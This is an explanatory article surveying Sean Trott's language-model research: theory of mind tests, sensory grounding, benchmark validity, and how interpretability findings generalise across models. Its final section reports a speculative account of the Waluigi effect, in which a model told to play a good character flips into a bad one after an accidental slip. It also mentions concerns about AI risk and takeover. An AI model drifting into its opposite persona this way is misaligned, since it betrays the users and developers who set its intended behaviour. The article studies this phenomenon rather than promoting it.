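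de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, Grok 3 mini and the open-weight DeepSeek R1. All four gave the right answer, for the right reason, to every standard false belief story. Only Grok slipped on the harder kind, which asks what one character believes that another believes. The researchers also wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's changes, two for each. The models handled most of them well, including the transparent container with a misleading label.

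The four models still did poorly on two changes to the task. When someone moved an object between transparent containers, GPT-5 got half marks and the others scored zero. When the object lay on the containers instead of in them, all four scored zero. In one of these stories, Lin moves Adu's flower while Adu is out. The expected answer is that Adu will see the flower when he comes back, but Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look in the old spot.

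de Haan and colleagues think the models fail because one has to picture the room. Claude's remark fits a shortcut at least as well, since it took the story for the familiar one and answered that. The missing inference that Pi and colleagues found cannot be the whole explanation, because the same models knew what a transparent container reveals when it had a misleading label. With two stories for each change, the evidence is thin either way.

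*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) used a different kind of task, in which a model has to plan and act to make others believe something. On the false belief part, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 21 points below them.

The claim that LLMs in general reason less well than people about false beliefs is therefore out of date, though it holds for the open-weight models that Trott tested. The newer results do not show that text alone is enough, because companies train reasoning models such as GPT-5 both on text and by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

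### Pictures and the senses

Text might also fall short in teaching what things look, sound and feel like. In 1990 Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, in which words that get their meaning only from other words never connect with the world. Trott writes in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* that bodily experience is probably crucial for building mental models of the world and may matter for learning language too.

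A model can learn a good deal about "red" from the words that appear around it. But *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that what models learn about the senses and movement from language alone is poor by human standards. An obvious remedy is to train them on pictures as well.

Many psychologists think that people understand a sentence partly by simulating what it describes, using some of the same mental processes as seeing and moving. For example, someone who reads "The egg was in the skillet" imagines a fried egg, even though the sentence doesn't mention the egg's shape. Jones and Trott (2024), in *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation*, adapted experiments on this idea to models trained on both text and images. A model that infers the implied shape should match the sentence more closely to a picture of a fried egg than to one of a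 whole egg. The models did this for shape, but the results for colour and orientation were mixed, even though the models could detect those features when the sentence stated them.

A longer study from the same year, *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024), found that models picked up implied shape and colour but not size, orientation or volume. Even for shape and colour, the models did not fully account for people's responses. For shape, a model called ViLT predicted people's responses better than CLIP did, although CLIP had learned from vastly more data. ViLT processes words and images together in one network, whereas CLIP has a separate network for each. Combining words and images early may be closer to what people do, but a comparison of two models cannot establish that.

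Training on images may teach models less about the senses than one would expect. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on more than 1,700 questions about the senses. Models trained with images did no better than those trained on text alone, and the models did worst on questions about vision, where images should help most.

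One reason may be that models can learn some of the same things from text as from images. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text. The two kinds represented their inputs in partly similar ways, most clearly in the middle and later layers. The similarity held when the researchers changed only how a picture looked, but collapsed when they removed objects from the picture or scrambled the words of the caption, so it seems to depend on what the picture and the caption are about.

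## How language models should be studied, and his views on AI

All these studies rest on the assumption that experiments on a language model can produce knowledge worth having. *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) defended that assumption when ChatGPT was a few months old and reporters were writing about the medical and law exams it had passed. LLM-ology is Trott's name for the scientific study of how LLMs behave and how they work internally, adapted from "BERT-ology", a half-joking term for research into how BERT worked.

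Trott argues that language models need investigating even though researchers can look up every number in them, because an explanation has to compress what it explains. Someone could calculate from BERT's weights whether it gives "sugar" or "soap" a higher probability at the end of a particular sentence, but still not know how it will handle a whole class of sentences. A map that reproduced the land atom by atom would be no help to a traveller for the same reason.

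He divides the field into behaviourist and internalist LLM-ology. Behaviourist LLM-ology studies what a model produces in response to chosen inputs, as a cognitive psychologist would. The false belief experiments are an example. Internalist LLM-ology studies the activity inside the model, as a neuroscientist would. In 2019, for example, Ian Tenney and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on the activity in BERT's layers. It could identify a word's part of speech from the early layers, but needed later ones to identify what a pronoun referred to. Trott thinks the two approaches work well together, with behavioural tests to establish what a model can do and internal ones to find out how.

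### Objections to LLM-ology

Trott grants three objections to studying language models. Models change so quickly that whatever researchers learn about GPT-3 may be useless once GPT-4 arrives. LLMs are also tools that people built, like toaster ovens, which nobody experiments on to learn about the world. Finally, the models may be too hard to understand. A classifier can find a word's part of speech in a layer of BERT even if BERT makes no use of it, so it is unclear whether such results amount to understanding the model.

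Trott's answer about toaster ovens is the most convincing. Engineers designed them to make toast, so somebody knows how they work. If people had hooked up some wires by accident and found burnt toast, they would have rushed to find out why, and LLMs are closer to that case. LLMs are also widely used. People who want to release them quickly will need to know what went wrong when something breaks, and people who want to wait will need evidence for waiting.

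LLMs may also help test old arguments about the mind. Noam Chomsky held that children hear too little language to learn grammar without some innate knowledge. If a model learned grammar from only as much language as a child encounters, his argument would be weaker.

Trott's answers on difficulty and speed are weaker. On difficulty, he notes that cognitive science also explains only narrow pieces of behaviour, which is true but not very reassuring. His later work with Rivière gives a better answer, because disabling an attention head can show whether a model uses it. He had no direct reply on speed in 2023, but he returned to it in a post on what he calls the "moving target" problem, published in *The Counterfactual* on 27 March 2025, and then in a paper that September.

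With closed models, researchers also depend on the company for access. Trott's team could run the false belief study on GPT-3 only because OpenAI provided the probabilities of individual words. By July 2025, Trott thought AI companies were focusing more on products than on tools for reproducible research. He found this understandable, but wrote that his own move to open models over the same period was no coincidence.

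In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, including Trott, Bergen and Jones, argue that missing information about how a company built and runs a model threatens the conclusions researchers draw from it. For instance, researchers who don't know what text a model was trained on can't rule out that the text included their test. The group considers current closed models generally unsuitable for science, with some notable exceptions.

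Two members of the group, Trott and Rivière, had themselves used a closed model, GPT-4 Turbo, in a 2024 study of whether it could judge how readable a text is. Its ratings of 4,724 English excerpts had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, higher than that of traditional readability formulas. In an experiment with 59 people, they found that the model could also make texts easier or harder to read, though much of the variation in people's judgments remained unexplained. They also questioned whether "readability" is a well-defined quality, since it depends on who is reading and why.

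### What a test score means

That last doubt is about construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to. Tests designed for people rely on assumptions about people. A law exam covers a small part of a lawyer's work, but it is useful because people who pass can usually do much of the rest. A model might pass without being able to do the rest, so the same score can mean different things for a person and a model.

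In his 2023 defence, Trott complained about people who posted a screenshot of one conversation as proof that ChatGPT was brilliant or hopeless. One showed ChatGPT describing the benefits of eating crushed glass. He accepts that such examples are a crude kind of LLM-ology, but a single exchange can hardly show what a model can do. He wants researchers to state which ability they are testing, justify how they measure it, and claim no more than the measurement supports.

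In the same post he calls himself a "duck tester", although he and his co-authors took no side on the duck test in their GPT-3 paper. A duck tester credits a model with an ability because of how it behaves, and has little other evidence for that ability if the test of the behaviour is bad. This gives him a particular reason to care about construct validity.

Trott also wonders whether an LLM should be compared with an individual person. Because an LLM has learned from the writing of a vast number of people, it may be more like a chorus, a society, or language itself. If so, measuring its intelligence or political orientation with tests for individuals could be a category error.

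In *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, the Oxford Internet Institute describes a review of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. The reviewers found that many had unclear definitions or weak methods of analysis.

Even a test of the right ability can mislead about how much better one model is than another. Suppose a model's score rises from 40 to 50, and later from 80 to 90. Whether these ten-point gains are equal gains in ability depends on how ability relates to the score. The formulas below are invented, and gains can be compared only within the same row.

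| Relation between ability and score | Gain in ability, 40 to 50 | Gain in ability, 80 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: ability = score | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential: ability = 2^(score/10) | 16 | 256 |
| Logarithmic: ability = 100 × log₁₀(score) | 9.7 | 5.1 |

If the relation is exponential, the second gain is 16 times as large as the first. A regulator who required new safety checks after every ten-point rise would then treat very different changes alike. Trott raised this problem in his newsletter in March 2025. In *Graduating the Benchmark Scale* (2026), he and Oisín Parkinson-Coombs argue that the form of the relation should influence decisions about regulation and about when to release a model.

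They compare it to a problem from the early history of thermometers. A thermometer shows temperature as the height of a liquid in a tube. Equal marks on the tube stand for equal steps in temperature only if the liquid expands evenly, but checking this requires already having a way to measure temperature. This is the problem of nomic measurement. Scientists got around it gradually, through what philosophers call epistemic iteration. They began with the feeling of hot and cold and built instruments that roughly agreed with it. Then they used those instruments to correct judgments based on feeling and to develop better instruments.

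Trott and Parkinson-Coombs think a similar approach could have modest success with benchmarks, if researchers are clear about their goals and their theory of the ability they are measuring. The theory may be the harder part. When two thermometers in the same water disagree, at least one is wrong, but two reasoning tests that disagree may be measuring different abilities, as theory of mind tests seem to do.

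Gregory Lewis discusses a related problem in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). The steps on the Celsius scale are equal, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the scale's zero is not a true zero. Saying that one model is ten times better than another would likewise require a scale with a true zero as well as equal steps.

### When a finding holds for another model

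A researcher who finds a mechanism in GPT-2 may not have learned anything about other models. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), Trott calls this one of the central challenges of the field. Every study uses a sample of models, often just one, and it is unclear what population the sample represents.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, first asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. Attention heads can't be matched across models by their number within a layer, because the order is arbitrary. Biologists have a similar problem with cells in different brains, which they match by properties such as function, timing and connections. Trott proposes five axes of correspondence for models.

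| Axis | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both have heads that do the same job |
| Positional | The heads are in the same layer, or equally far through the network |
| Developmental | The heads appear at the same point in training |
| Relational | The heads interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | The heads' weights fall in the same region of the space of possible weights |

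Induction heads do well on several of these axes. They help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. If "Sean Trott" appears early in a text and "Sean" appears again later, an induction head helps the model predict "Trott". Researchers have found such heads in models of various sizes, at similar stages of training and similar relative depths. The heads also work with another kind of head that attends to the previous token. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

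Trott's own test case is heads of this second kind, which he calls 1-back heads. He expected even small models to have them, because the previous token is so useful for predicting the next one. For each head h, he calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it:

R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A_h(i, j) is head h's attention from token i to token j. The average excludes the first token because nothing comes before it. In "The cat sat down", with each word as one token, if the attention is 0.9 from "cat" to "The", 0.6 from "sat" to "cat", and 0.6 from "down" to "sat", the head's score is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.7.

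He ran this analysis on a laptop, using ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. He tested 36 Pythia models, all trained on the same data, at 16 checkpoints each. The models came in four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine versions of each size. The versions had different random seeds, which set the values a model has before training.

The heads appeared in all of them around training step 1,000, after roughly two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. Over training, the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The shared starting point is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly.

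Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and their scores peaked higher. Two models of different sizes also developed more similarly when both were larger. Trott notes that this may fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that larger models with more training data represent things in increasingly similar ways.

The models agreed much less on where the heads were. In the smallest models, the heads tended to be in either the third or the fourth layer, depending on the seed. Models of different sizes had little in common beyond some sign of a peak in the middle layers. When Trott compared attention to the previous token with a token's attention to itself, he got the same results for timing but not for position. He did not test whether the models use these heads to make predictions, so the study shows only what the heads attend to.

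Trott answers several objections to the project. One is that some researchers may only want to understand one particular model. He agrees that they don't need a theory of generalizability, but he thinks the field mostly aims to find general mechanisms, and is right to. Otherwise, as Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020, researchers might have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Another objection is that automated tools may one day find the mechanisms in each new model, which would reduce the need to extrapolate. Trott replies that researchers would then have a mass of findings and still need a way to describe what the models have in common.

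Trott concedes that doing the same job is probably the only strict requirement for two mechanisms to count as the same, but the other axes can reveal informative differences, such as the earlier appearance of 1-back heads in larger models. He also admits that few developers publish multiple seeds or checkpoints, and that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. He thinks this makes generalizability harder to study but no less important. Researchers can use Pythia and OLMo 2, and they don't need checkpoints to compare positions.

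The test case is also narrow, since it covers a simple kind of head in closely related models. Trott chose a simple case because findings that didn't carry over here would be unlikely to carry over in harder ones. The findings did carry over, but this only partly answers the old objection that models change too fast, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 differ by far more than a random seed.

### Opacity, misalignment and the pace of AI

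People sometimes say that LLMs are "grown, not made" to explain how little anyone understands them. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* (2025), Trott expresses mixed feelings about the phrase. He likes that it conveys how people can create something without fully controlling it. A gardener chooses the soil and seeds but doesn't direct the growth. Similarly, engineers choose the training data and the network's design but not the mechanisms that develop inside it.

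His reservation is that the phrase doesn't explain what is unknown. Engineers know what they train a model to do and how the training works, but they often don't know why it also learns to do other things, or how its weights produce those abilities. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes, and that turns out to have learned to drive. He plans to describe the gaps directly in future. But a reviewer of one of his papers objected that researchers already know more or less how these models work.

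In 2023 Trott speculated about a form of misalignment, a gap between what people want an AI system to do and what it has learned to do. Cleo Nardo's essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) had claimed that training an LLM to have a good property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Trott offered an explanation in a post in *The Counterfactual*, *AI (mis)alignment, Waluigi, and the Knobe Effect*.

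He starts from the idea that an LLM predicts text better if it models whoever is producing the text. When the LLM writes, its own words become part of the text it continues, so it is in effect modelling itself. It also chooses words partly at random, so it will sometimes write something out of character. For example, it might call a croissant delicious after being instructed to hate croissants.

These slips could go in either direction, but Trott suggests that bad ones have more effect. In a 2003 study, Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a programme to raise profits, knowing that it will affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. If LLMs have learned this asymmetry from human writing, a model playing a good character may continue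 as though a bad slip were deliberate and the character were therefore bad. A good slip by a bad character would be easier to treat as an accident.

Trott called the argument "almost entirely speculative". He had tried only one example on ChatGPT, which showed a bias like people's, and said his main goal was to test the idea properly. He doesn't appear to have published a test. His papers in the ACL Anthology, a library of computational linguistics research, don't include one, and neither do his newsletter's lists of posts for 2023 and 2025, judging by their titles.

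The comparison with Knobe's study is loose because the chairman knows about the side effect in advance, while the model's slip is an accident. Also, a model whose answers about the chairman match people's might not apply the same standard to its own words. A researcher could test this by inserting equally strong good and bad slips into a model's text and measuring how much each changes the text it generates next.

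In the March 2023 defence of LLM-ology, Trott wrote that he was "definitely sympathetic" to the idea of working to slow AI development. He wrote in a footnote that the risks were uncertain but numerous, and the benefits comparatively small. He therefore favoured at least moving slowly and keeping a human in the loop in most, if not all, applications. He did not estimate how likely any of the risks were.

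He worried that research like his might help perpetuate the development of larger and possibly more dangerous models, or give it "ideological cover". He had heard versions of this concern from people worried about alignment and from people worried about more immediate harms, and wrote that he wasn't sure what to do about it.

His later papers offer some reasons to continue the research. In the generalizability paper, Trott writes that understanding models' mechanisms could help people build safer models, and that better benchmarks could help regulators. But a company could point to such research to justify building larger models. Trott doesn't appear to have withdrawn or repeated his support for slowing down. His 2025 post on opacity mentions *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of human extinction from superhuman AI, but only because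 discussions of the book use the "grown, not made" metaphor.
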